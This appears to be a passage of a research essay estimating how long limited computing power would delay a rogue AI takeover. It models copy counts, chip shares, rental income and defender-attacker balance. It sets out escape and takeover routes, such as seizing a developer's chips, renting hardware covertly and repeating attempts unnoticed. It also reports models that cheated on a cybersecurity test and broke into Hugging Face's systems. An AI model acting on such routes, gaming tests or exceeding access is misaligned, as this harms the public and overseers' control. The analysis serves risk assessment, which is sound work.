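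This helps because the threshold is the least certain number in the calculation. The answer changes by only about two years across the working range of 10,000 to 1 million workers. That difference still matters, because the whole period of protection may last no more than two years.

If growth varies from year to year, the shortfall closes when the yearly growth factors multiply to its size. Costs often fall fastest just after a capability appears, so suppose compute per copy falls tenfold in the first year and threefold a year after that, while raw compute grows 2.6-fold every year. The number of copies then grows 26-fold in the first year, and a thousandfold shortfall lasts 2.8 years instead of 3.4.

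### Counting each gain once

The last column of the table probably counts some gains from faster memory twice, while the 7.8-fold column leaves them out. The best estimate lies between the two.

Multiplying the tenfold annual fall in price by the growth in chips would be a worse mistake, because the price already reflects cheaper chips. That would give 26-fold growth every year, enough to close a hundredfold shortfall in 17 months. Price is the right measure for someone with a fixed budget, and the stock of chips for someone who controls a fixed share of the hardware.

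A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. With the threefold efficiency gain, growth at OpenAI's rate would multiply the number of copies by 12, which is still between the table's last two columns.

### A first dangerous model that is cheap to run

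If the first AI able to plan a takeover needs about as much computing power to run as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's roughly 7 million H100-equivalents could run 7 to 70 million human-equivalent workers. With a threshold of 100,000 workers, the initial number would be 70 to 700 times the threshold, so scarcity would give no protection.

Protection could then come only from limits on the AI's access to chips. With 1% of OpenAI's hardware, the AI would have 70,000 to 700,000 workers. At the low end, it would fall short of the threshold by a factor of 1.4, and growth of 7.8-fold a year would close that gap in two months. With 0.1%, it would have 7,000 to 70,000 workers, and protection would last between two and 15 months.

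### A first dangerous model that costs thousands of dollars a task

Now suppose the AI needs $3,000 of computing for a task that takes a skilled person one hour. At $2 per H100-hour, that is 1,500 H100-hours. Matching one person's eight-hour day takes 12,000 H100-hours, or 500 chips running around the clock. OpenAI's 7 million could therefore run 14,000 workers, and the calculation is:

**ln(100,000 ÷ 14,000) ÷ ln(7.8) = 1.97 ÷ 2.05 = about one year**

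At 13.8-fold growth, the protection lasts nine months. With a threshold of 10,000 workers there is no protection, and with a threshold of 1 million it lasts about two years.

The next table compares the two cases for different shares of OpenAI's chips. The ranges for the costly model come from the two growth rates, and the ranges for the cheap model also reflect uncertainty about the number of workers.

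| Share of chips | Workers, cheap model | Protection | Workers, costly model | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 to 70 million | None | 14,000 | 0.7 to 1.0 years |
| 10% | 0.7 to 7 million | None | 1,400 | 1.6 to 2.1 years |
| 1% | 70,000 to 700,000 | 0 to 0.2 years | 140 | 2.5 to 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 7,000 to 70,000 | 0.1 to 1.3 years | 14 | 3.4 to 4.3 years |

Each row assumes that the AI's share of chips stays the same. An AI that began with 1% of its developer's chips and then gained control of the rest would eliminate a hundredfold shortfall at once. The longer periods in the table therefore depend on data centre security as well as the cost of running the model.

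An escaped AI that had to rent its chips would instead be limited by its income. Each worker would cost $24,000 a day, so 100,000 of them would cost $2.4 billion a day. With an income of $10 million a day, the AI could afford only about 420 workers, and prices would have to fall 240-fold before it could afford all 100,000. That would take 2.4 years at the central estimate of a tenfold annual fall in price, 5.0 years if prices fell threefold a year, and 1.5 years if they fell 40-fold a year.

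The AI's income probably wouldn't stay fixed after the first year or so. If its work is worth $120 an hour, the rate Toby Ord used for a software engineer, running a copy would at first cost 25 times what the copy could earn. If prices fell tenfold a year, a copy would break even in about 17 months. After that, each copy could pay for its own chips and help pay for more, as long as the AI could find customers without revealing what it was.

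The phrase "thousands of dollars a task" can also mislead, because tasks differ in length. If the $3,000 task takes a person five minutes, as a simple puzzle might, each worker needs 6,000 chips. OpenAI could run fewer than 1,200 workers, and the protection would last about two years even if the AI had all the chips. If the task takes a person a 40-hour week, the cost is $75 an hour, OpenAI could run 560,000 workers, and scarcity would give no protection.

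Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws the same distinction and concludes that most recent AI progress probably does not come from an unsustainable increase in inference. If that continues, the first dangerous model is more likely to be cheap to run than expensive. A developer could still reach the capability early by spending heavily on each task.

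### What AI 2027 assumed

The main forecasts of AI computing power project how many AI copies could run and when. None states a protection period directly, but these projections are enough to calculate one.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the hardware behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. By the end of that year, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The paper's detailed table gives lower figures, with 600,000 copies each producing 430 tokens a second. That is about 32 times human speed, on the same assumption that a person thinks at ten words a second.

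Dean's calculation also shows how much an operator gives up for speed. It assumes 1,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The parameters take up 5 terabytes of each chip's memory when stored at 4 bits each. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes are left for the text that the copies are working on, enough for 440 copies per chip. The 1,000 chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

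To make the copies as fast as possible, the operator can instead spread the model across groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. That leaves 1,000 copies, each generating 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls to about a fifteenth.

Scarcity gives no protection in this scenario. The first AI that is better than any human programmer arrives in early 2027, and the leading company immediately runs 300,000 copies of it at 230 tokens a second. That exceeds the working threshold of 100,000 workers even if each copy counts as only one worker. The copies use 6% of the company's chips because Dean expects that adding more AI researchers would help little without more computing power for their experiments.

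In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Dean had expected 15 gigawatts for 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same equipment.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
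| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million, if growth was 2.6-fold |
| Leading company's average in 2026 | 4 million | About 3.8 million for OpenAI |
| Leading company's spending on compute in 2026 | $30–40 billion | Close to $40 billion a year for Anthropic |

The estimate for OpenAI assumes steady growth from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to 7 million over the year. The figure for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI, which found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Li and Bye estimate that leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, faster than the roughly threefold growth Dean assumed.

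The hardware forecast has therefore held up well, though it was slightly too low for the world as a whole. Its accuracy is much weaker evidence for the scenario's estimate of the number of copies in late 2027. Dean says the estimates of how the company uses its chips depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the estimates of how many chips exist do. In the scenario, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of an ordinary researcher to far beyond any human's.

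### Projections to 2030

Another way to project the number of copies is to estimate how many could run on the chips used for each year's largest training run. The table assumes that each run lasts 100 days and takes the run's size from a projection that extends Epoch AI's model of the limits on training. The third column assumes that each copy uses 10^15 operations a second, Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. The last column starts from about 675,000 copies of GPT-4, a rough estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic in 2024, and assumes that better models will need no more computing power to run.

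| Year | Largest training run (operations) | Copies matching a brain | Copies at GPT-4's running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 112,000 | 31 million |
| 2027 | 3.9 × 10^27 | 449,000 | 125 million |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.8 million | 498 million |
| 2029 | 6.2 × 10^28 | 7.2 million | 2.0 billion |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10^29 | 22 million | 6.1 billion |

The two counts differ by a factor of nearly 280 because they assume different amounts of compute per copy. Both grow about fourfold a year until 2029, so the brain-based count, which is the lower one, trails the other by only about four years. The brain-based count for 2030 is a little below the other count for 2026.

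Even the lower count starts above the working threshold, and it is probably too low for 2026. OpenAI's 7 million H100-equivalents, running at 5–30% of full speed, could match 700,000 to 4 million brains. That puts the company one to two and a half years ahead of the projection.

In the same projection, electricity becomes the main limit in 2030, and growth in training compute slows to about 1.6-fold a year. If the supply of chips for running copies also grew at that rate, and efficiency still improved threefold a year, the number of copies would grow 4.8-fold a year. A hundredfold shortfall that began in 2030 would then last 2.9 years, compared with 1.9 years at the earlier rate of hardware growth.

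Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects more confidently that growth will continue until the end of the decade, with the installed capacity of leading AI chips growing 2.3-fold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly efficiency gain, the number of copies those chips could run would grow 6.9-fold a year, or about 2,300-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Even if the chips could run only a thousandth of the copies needed for a takeover at the end of 2026, they could run enough before 2031.

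Li and Bye's projection gives a shorter period of protection for the world as a whole. If the first dangerous model needed 1,000 times as much compute per copy as today's most capable models, the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run 33,000 to 170,000 copies, which would work as many hours as 140,000 to 700,000 people. That is above the threshold even without any gain in efficiency. However, the projection counts every chip, and a rogue AI would start with a small share of them.

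### When does the clock start?

The protection period begins when a dangerous capability first appears, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave one of the earliest dates. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover in that time would require the capability to appear, and any protection period to end, by 2029.

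The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Dwarkesh Patel published in the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives still later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of prediction, in 2047.

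These dates refer to different events. An AI could become dangerous long before it surpasses most professionals in every occupation, since a takeover may not require skill at accounting or translation. The later forecasts are therefore closer to upper limits for when AI first becomes dangerous.

A later start may not bring more protection, because the number of chips will keep growing in the meantime. At the end of 2026, OpenAI has about 70 H100-equivalents for each of the 100,000 workers in the working threshold. At $2 per H100-hour, running those chips costs about $420 per hour of human work. If a dangerous model costs less than that to run, OpenAI's chips can already run enough copies to match the 100,000 workers.

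If OpenAI's stock of chips grows only as fast as the world's, the limit will be about 1,200 H100-equivalents per worker by the end of 2029. It would be more than 200,000 by the end of 2040, even if growth slowed to 2.3-fold a year until 2030 and 1.6-fold after that. If the first dangerous model arrived that late, scarcity would protect against it only if it used an extraordinary amount of hardware per worker. It could do so if the compute needed for frontier work keeps rising as fast as the supply of chips, but the evidence for such a rise is disputed.

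The date and the growth rate are also related. If dangerous AI arrives by 2029, it will probably be because researchers are improving models very quickly, and the cost per copy will probably be falling quickly too. If it arrives in the 2040s, both trends may have slowed. The short periods in the table of shortfalls therefore fit Christiano's dates best, and the longer ones fit Erdil's.

### Brakes on growth

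The final table shows how several changes would affect the protection period. The baseline is 7.8-fold growth a year, the product of 2.6-fold growth in chips and threefold gains in efficiency.

| What changes | Hundredfold shortfall | Thousandfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Spending on chips falls by half | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
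| Power for AI stops growing | 3.5 years | 5.2 years |
| No new chips | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| No new chips, and efficiency gains slow to twofold | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| Efficiency research goes twice as fast | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Efficiency research goes four times as fast | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |

In late 2026, people worried about money more than any other limit on the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same pace.

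Raising money has since become harder. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that the main index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

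Even if spending stopped growing, the threshold would come only eight months later in the hundredfold case. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents during 2026, buyers added 32 million. With the same spending and 30% more computing power per dollar each year, they would add 42 million in 2027, 54 million in 2028 and 70 million in 2029. The stock would still grow 4.2-fold in three years, compared with almost 18-fold in the baseline. Efficiency gains would multiply the number of copies by a further 27.

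A crash could also leave data centres with idle hardware that a rogue AI could rent cheaply, which would remove some of the protection that slower construction gives.

Electricity would limit AI's growth more slowly. Dean expected AI to need 29 gigawatts in 2026 and about 60 at the end of 2027, when the United States would be using about 3.5% of its generating capacity for AI. Local grids may struggle to supply large data centres, but developers can spread work across several sites. If the total electricity supply for AI stopped growing, operators could still replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Dean puts this improvement at 26% a year, based on the trend. The table may understate the delay because its figures depend on operators replacing chips fast enough to match that trend.

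Factories are another limit on the supply of chips. Dean expected the number of AI chips to grow about 1.65-fold a year through 2027, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. The factories that make the processors could make many more for AI, which used at most 3% of the most suitable production lines in 2023. After 2027, Dean expected those lines to become the limit and growth to slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

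Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth in new computing capacity has declined further since 2024. The decline is not statistically significant, and it may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had just begun to ship.

A war over Taiwan, where factories make most advanced AI chips, could stop new supplies almost completely. The number of AI copies would then grow only through better models and software, and a hundredfold shortfall would last just over four years. It would last longer if old chips wore out, or if companies could no longer train the large models from which small ones learn. Scarcity would protect people for a decade in only one case in the table, where the shortfall is a thousandfold and efficiency only doubles each year.

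### When AI improves its own efficiency

AI could shorten the protection period by speeding up research into cheaper models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. This shows that the people who work on efficiency are relying on AI much more, though it does not prove that their research is going faster.

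If research went twice as fast, a year would bring two years' worth of efficiency gains, or ninefold instead of threefold. In Dean's scenario, AI speeds up AI research fourfold in early 2027 and tenfold in the following quarter. Even at the fourfold rate, the compute needed per copy would fall 81-fold in a year, and a thousandfold shortfall would close in about 15 months.

That rate would be hard to sustain, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips used for experiments can't also run copies. Dean expects experiments to take up 35% of the leading company's computing power by late 2027, up from 6% in 2026. The easiest savings may also run out quickly. A doubling of the pace for a year or two is more plausible than a fourfold increase for the whole period.

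The costly model in the worked case would itself be a powerful tool for this research. A rogue AI with 1% of OpenAI's chips would have only 140 workers, too few to add much to the work of the roughly 10,000 people at frontier AI companies. But the model's developer could run 7,000 workers on half of its chips, and would have a strong commercial reason to use them to cut the model's cost.

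## Do cheaper copies help defenders as much as a rogue AI?

The protection periods above depend only on how many copies a dangerous AI could run. But its opponents would have AI too, and improvements that make the dangerous AI cheaper to run usually make theirs cheaper as well. If a takeover attempt is a contest between two populations of AI, their relative size may matter more than the size of either one.

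The argument for symmetry follows from the formula for counting copies, compute divided by compute per copy. If both sides run equally efficient models, the compute per copy cancels out:

**defenders' copies ÷ rogue copies = defenders' compute ÷ rogue AI's compute**

An efficiency gain available to both sides leaves the ratio of defenders' copies to the rogue AI's unchanged. Suppose defenders run 1,000,000 copies and a rogue AI runs 1,000. If the compute needed per copy falls to a tenth, they can run 10,000,000 and 10,000 on the same hardware, which is still 1,000 to 1.

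| | Defenders' copies | Rogue copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| After the gain | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

The rogue AI is as badly outnumbered as before, but it now has enough copies for any plan that needs a fixed number between 1,000 and 10,000. For example, a plan that needs 5,000 copies, however many the defenders have, was impossible before the gain and is possible after it.

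Some parts of a takeover attempt probably do have fixed requirements. Designing a more capable successor takes a certain amount of research, whatever the defenders are doing. Other parts get harder as the defenders grow, such as outbidding them for chips. A simple rule combines the two:

**copies needed = the larger of M and s × D**

M is the fixed minimum number of copies the rogue AI needs, D is the number of copies the defenders have, and s is the smallest fraction of D with which the rogue AI could succeed. The rogue AI therefore needs M copies or s times D, whichever is larger. Suppose M is 5,000, and an efficiency gain raises the defenders' copies from 1 million to 10 million and the rogue AI's from 1,000 to 10,000. If s is 1%, the rogue AI needs 10,000 copies before the gain and 100,000 after it, so it has a tenth of what it needs both times. If s is 0.05%, it needs 5,000 copies both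 before and after, so the gain takes it past the threshold. The symmetry argument works only if the number of defenders' copies determines how many the rogue AI needs.

A rogue AI can fall further behind the defenders and still reach the fixed number of copies a plan requires. Suppose it never gains another chip, while each year the defenders' hardware grows 2.6-fold and efficiency triples for both sides. After two years the defenders have about 61 million copies and the rogue AI has 9,000. The defenders' advantage has grown from 1,000 to 1 to almost 6,800 to 1, but the rogue AI now has enough copies for the plan that needs 5,000.

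The ratio also overstates the defenders' strength, because most of their copies do ordinary paid work. If only 1% of the million copies work on security, the rogue AI faces 10,000 opponents and the real ratio is ten to one. A tenfold efficiency gain leaves that ratio unchanged only if defenders assign the same share of their new copies to security.

### Can defenders use the same strategies?

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more general version of the symmetry argument. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove that in some two-player games the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. Christiano's assumption is that people with similar resources and equally capable AI can use an equivalent of any strategy a hostile AI uses to gain lasting influence. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they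 should keep about 99% of the influence. Cheaper inference would not change this, since it gives both sides the same options.

The assumption that cheaper copies help both sides equally has several exceptions. The most important arises if developers cannot build AI that serves people as well as the rogue copies serve the rogue AI. People may then own most of the chips and still be unable to use them as effectively as the rogue AI uses its own.

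People may also care less about the distant future than a hostile AI does, and spend resources that the AI would save. Christiano thinks this could give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. Some people might hand resources to an AI that they wrongly trust.

Critics add that an AI which defers to its users will carry out some of their mistakes, and that it might be unable to use a strategy too subtle for them to understand and approve. Christiano replies that users need not understand every step. They can ask the AI to gain resources and influence for them while keeping them in control.

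Defenders face two further problems in a sudden takeover attempt. First, people need food, clean air and a working society, and copies of an AI do not, so an AI could make threats that people could not answer in kind. Second, to match a rogue AI's strategy, defenders would have to seize power themselves. Defenders with a million copies might be able to do this before a rogue AI with a thousand, but most governments and companies would not want to take over the world to stop someone else from doing it. They would have to wait and defend, which may be harder than seizing power first.

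### Wider access and better frontier models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more performance from each dollar of compute. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the organisations with the most money can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

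Their model is about training costs, but running costs have similar effects. The access effect can be even stronger for inference, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it.

Wider access to a dangerous model creates more chances to lose control of it. Suppose ten companies can run one, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 10%. If cheaper inference raises the number of operators to 1,000, that chance rises to about 63%, even if each operator's risk falls to 0.1%. But smaller operators have fewer chips, so a rogue AI that escaped from one would usually start with fewer copies.

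The performance effect can help defenders. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models trained by the largest investors, who could use those models to build defences before weaker developers catch up. They note that even a small lead can be a large advantage when AI systems compete directly. The largest investors have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead.

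However, Pilz and colleagues warn that better AI may not be enough in fields that strongly favour attack, possibly including biotechnology. A lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now buys almost no improvement. If the skills needed for a takeover have a similar ceiling, cheaper AI will eventually be about as good at them as the best AI.

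### What happens when both sides grow?

The likely winner between an attacker and a defender can change as both grow, even if the ratio between them stays the same. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) criticise the common practice of describing the balance between attack and defence by a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million will overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead treat the attacker's expected success as a function, F(A, D), of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. Expected success can rise or fall when both investments double.

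Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the budget closes the gap and makes the defence much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited that gap in 1940. They think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

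Garfinkel and Dafoe also modelled ground invasions and the search for unknown flaws in software. In both cases, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of investment, extra resources help the attacker find places the defender has not covered, but few such places remain once the defender has covered almost everything. They think this pattern could also apply to defence against drone swarms, but probably not to missile defence.

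A simplified calculation shows how the pattern arises in software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws that are equally hard to find, both sides search independently, and the defenders always search ten times as hard. If the attacker's search effort is a, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defenders miss is:

**100 × (1 − e^(−a)) × e^(−10a)**

The table starts with an effort of 0.001 and makes both sides' AI ten times as efficient at each step.

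| Efficiency | Attacker's chance of finding a given flaw | Defenders' chance | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 10 times | 1% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 10% | 63% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 63% | 99.995% | 0.003 |

The attacker has many more openings at 100 times the starting efficiency than at the beginning, but almost none at 1,000 times, even though the ratio of effort stays at ten to one throughout.

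Real software is less favourable to defenders. Programmers keep adding code with new flaws, some flaws are much harder to find than others, and finding a flaw does not fix it. The model also fits human weaknesses poorly, because defenders cannot find everyone an AI could bribe or persuade, or fix those weaknesses with an update.

Defenders also seem to be at a disadvantage in preventing break-ins, because they must protect every system, while an attacker needs to get into only one. If an attacker tries 500 systems and has a 1% chance with each, it has a 99% chance of getting into at least one. But a takeover requires more than one break-in, and a long plan gives defenders many chances to notice it. They may need to notice it only once. If a plan has 50 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each, the attacker has an 8% chance of finishing unnoticed.

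More copies help a rogue AI by letting it make more attempts, but they may also hurt it by giving defenders more activity to notice. Cheaper copies are therefore most useful to a rogue AI if it can survive a failed attempt and try again.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity already use similar AI models, so the field offers some evidence about which side benefits more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their best models to find flaws in important software before attackers could.

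Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large technology organisations disclosed each month. The total was about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, while the monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. This is good evidence that defenders can use better AI to do a lot of useful work within months. However, Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the increase. The count also leaves out undisclosed flaws. Anthropic says its project alone has found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

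A rising number of disclosures shows only that defenders have not run out of flaws to find. It does not necessarily mean more danger, as APNIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of articles from an internet registry, also notes. It does not show that defenders are winning either, because in the calculation above they find more flaws at every step, including the steps that help the attacker most.

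The lag between open and closed models shows how long defenders have to prepare. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used different tests from Lee and Barry, so the longer lag in October does not show that the gap has widened again.

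AISI's results also show the access effect on price. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, and a run cost about $46 instead of $85. On shorter tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, the average cost fell much further, from $12.50 to $0.28 in five months. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than an older and weaker Claude model, so the cheapest model was not a full substitute.

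These tests are limited evidence about a rogue AI because AISI's networks had no active defenders. The lag also matters mainly for an AI that starts from a model anyone can download. A new frontier model that went rogue would have the latest capabilities immediately, so defenders would not have months to prepare.

Data on actual harm were reassuring until the autumn. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. A large rise in attacks on ordinary people over that period is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected. For example, if each poll had 1,000 respondents, a rise from 10% to 12% could be due to chance.

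Criminals may also have had little need for new capabilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that old vulnerabilities still give them enough easy targets, and reports no increase by mid-September in attacks using previously unknown vulnerabilities. The flat figures may therefore reflect what attackers needed rather than what AI would let them do. A rogue AI would have different aims. It would gain little from robbing households and might avoid visible harm until it was strong enough to act, so the polls provide very little evidence about it.

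The polls also came before a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October, known as "Black October". A few weeks before the wave, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos and saw little public evidence that its release had changed much. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the wave, Lambert (2026) largely kept this view but was more nervous about it, and expected a period of expensive disruption. Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The evidence so far fits this view, but it concerns criminals with limited aims, who did not have to defeat everyone who opposed them.

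### Do defenders adopt improvements more slowly?

Defenders benefit from a better model only once they use it. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and defenders adopt each gain L years later than the rogue AI, the ratio of their copies to the AI's falls by a factor of g^L. At threefold annual gains, a one-year delay cuts a 1,000-to-one advantage to about 333 to one, and a two-year delay cuts it to about 111 to one. The loss grows further only if the delay gets longer. A large hardware advantage can therefore make up for slow adoption, at least in number of copies.

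Slow repairs are a more serious problem than slow purchases of AI. Defenders have to test a fix, distribute it and persuade people to install it, and more copies of an AI cannot speed up all of those steps. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can benefit from a published fix before users receive it. Schneier agrees with Microsoft that the time available to install fixes has shrunk to "immediately" (*Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*). Lambert cites a report that cyberattack responders were under strain in October.

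Some defenders are much slower than others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

The companies that run large data centres will probably adopt improvements much faster, since they build or sell AI themselves. They are also the defenders who matter most if a rogue AI needs many chips. A rogue AI may be slow to improve too, because it might have no research team and no access to its developer's latest software. Slow adoption by defenders therefore helps an AI that seeks influence through ordinary institutions more than one that tries to take over data centres.

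### Outside AI and the defenders' own copies

A rogue AI outside its developer's control has to find hardware, and most of the world's AI chips are in a few places. Stewart reports that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A few companies and governments could therefore watch most of the supply and cut off an AI that tried to use it.

This helps most when each copy needs many chips. The compute-intensive model in the previous section's example needs 500 H100-equivalents per worker, so 100,000 workers would need 50 million, almost all of the roughly 52 million in the world at the end of 2026. If the number of copies that the world's chips can run grows 7.8-fold a year, the same workers would need 12% of the chips after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.2% after three.

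Even 0.2% would then be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. An outside AI would struggle to get that many without anyone noticing. Concentrated hardware can therefore protect people for some time after the world has enough chips in total. But the protection weakens as the required share falls and would mostly disappear if a dangerous model could run on ordinary consumer hardware.

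Efficiency gains would increase the danger if the defenders' own copies were misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer did not intend. In the opening example, the million copies that seemed to protect people would be the threat, and a tenfold efficiency gain would raise their number to 10 million. The concentration of hardware would help them, because they would already be running on their developer's chips.

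A limited version of this has already happened. Epoch AI reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, though it said they had not used complex vulnerabilities. These models were trying to do well on tests, not to take power, but the incidents show that a developer's own copies can attack outsiders without first finding hardware.

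Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. A cheaper model from another developer can therefore be useful against more capable models, and efficiency gains would let a defender run more copies of it. Using a different model also makes it less likely that the attacking and defending models share a hidden aim.

Cheaper inference does not increase the number of human supervisors. If 1,000 people supervise a million copies, each person is responsible for 1,000 copies. After a tenfold efficiency gain, each is responsible for 10,000, unless the developer hires more people or leaves the extra capacity unused. Developers can have AI do more of the checking, which cheaper inference makes easier to afford. But they then need AI they can trust, and a developer that suspects its newest model may have to rely on an older, less capable one.

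## What is a short delay worth?

Even if scarce compute cannot prevent an AI takeover, it might delay it by one to three years. A defender of the scarcity argument can reply that this delay is valuable because it comes when a dangerous capability is new. At that point, few defences against the capability exist, and researchers have only just gained a real example to study.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly thinks that proposals to pause AI development in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what the extra time was for. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from them. Current models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

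Amodei wants the extra time before models reach a critical level of ability, but scarce computing power would provide it afterwards. Researchers could then study the dangerous model itself, but it might deceive them or escape. Testing it could also be expensive. If the model costs $3,000 a task, 10,000 test runs would cost $30 million, which a leading developer can afford but most universities cannot.

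### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner described a related delay, called an adaptation buffer. It is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare.

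Toner offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous models away from malicious people forever. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. AI is similar because the computing power needed for a fixed capability soon falls enough for it to run on a gaming chip.

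Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that as the number of developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control which systems exist and how they spread, so society should also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

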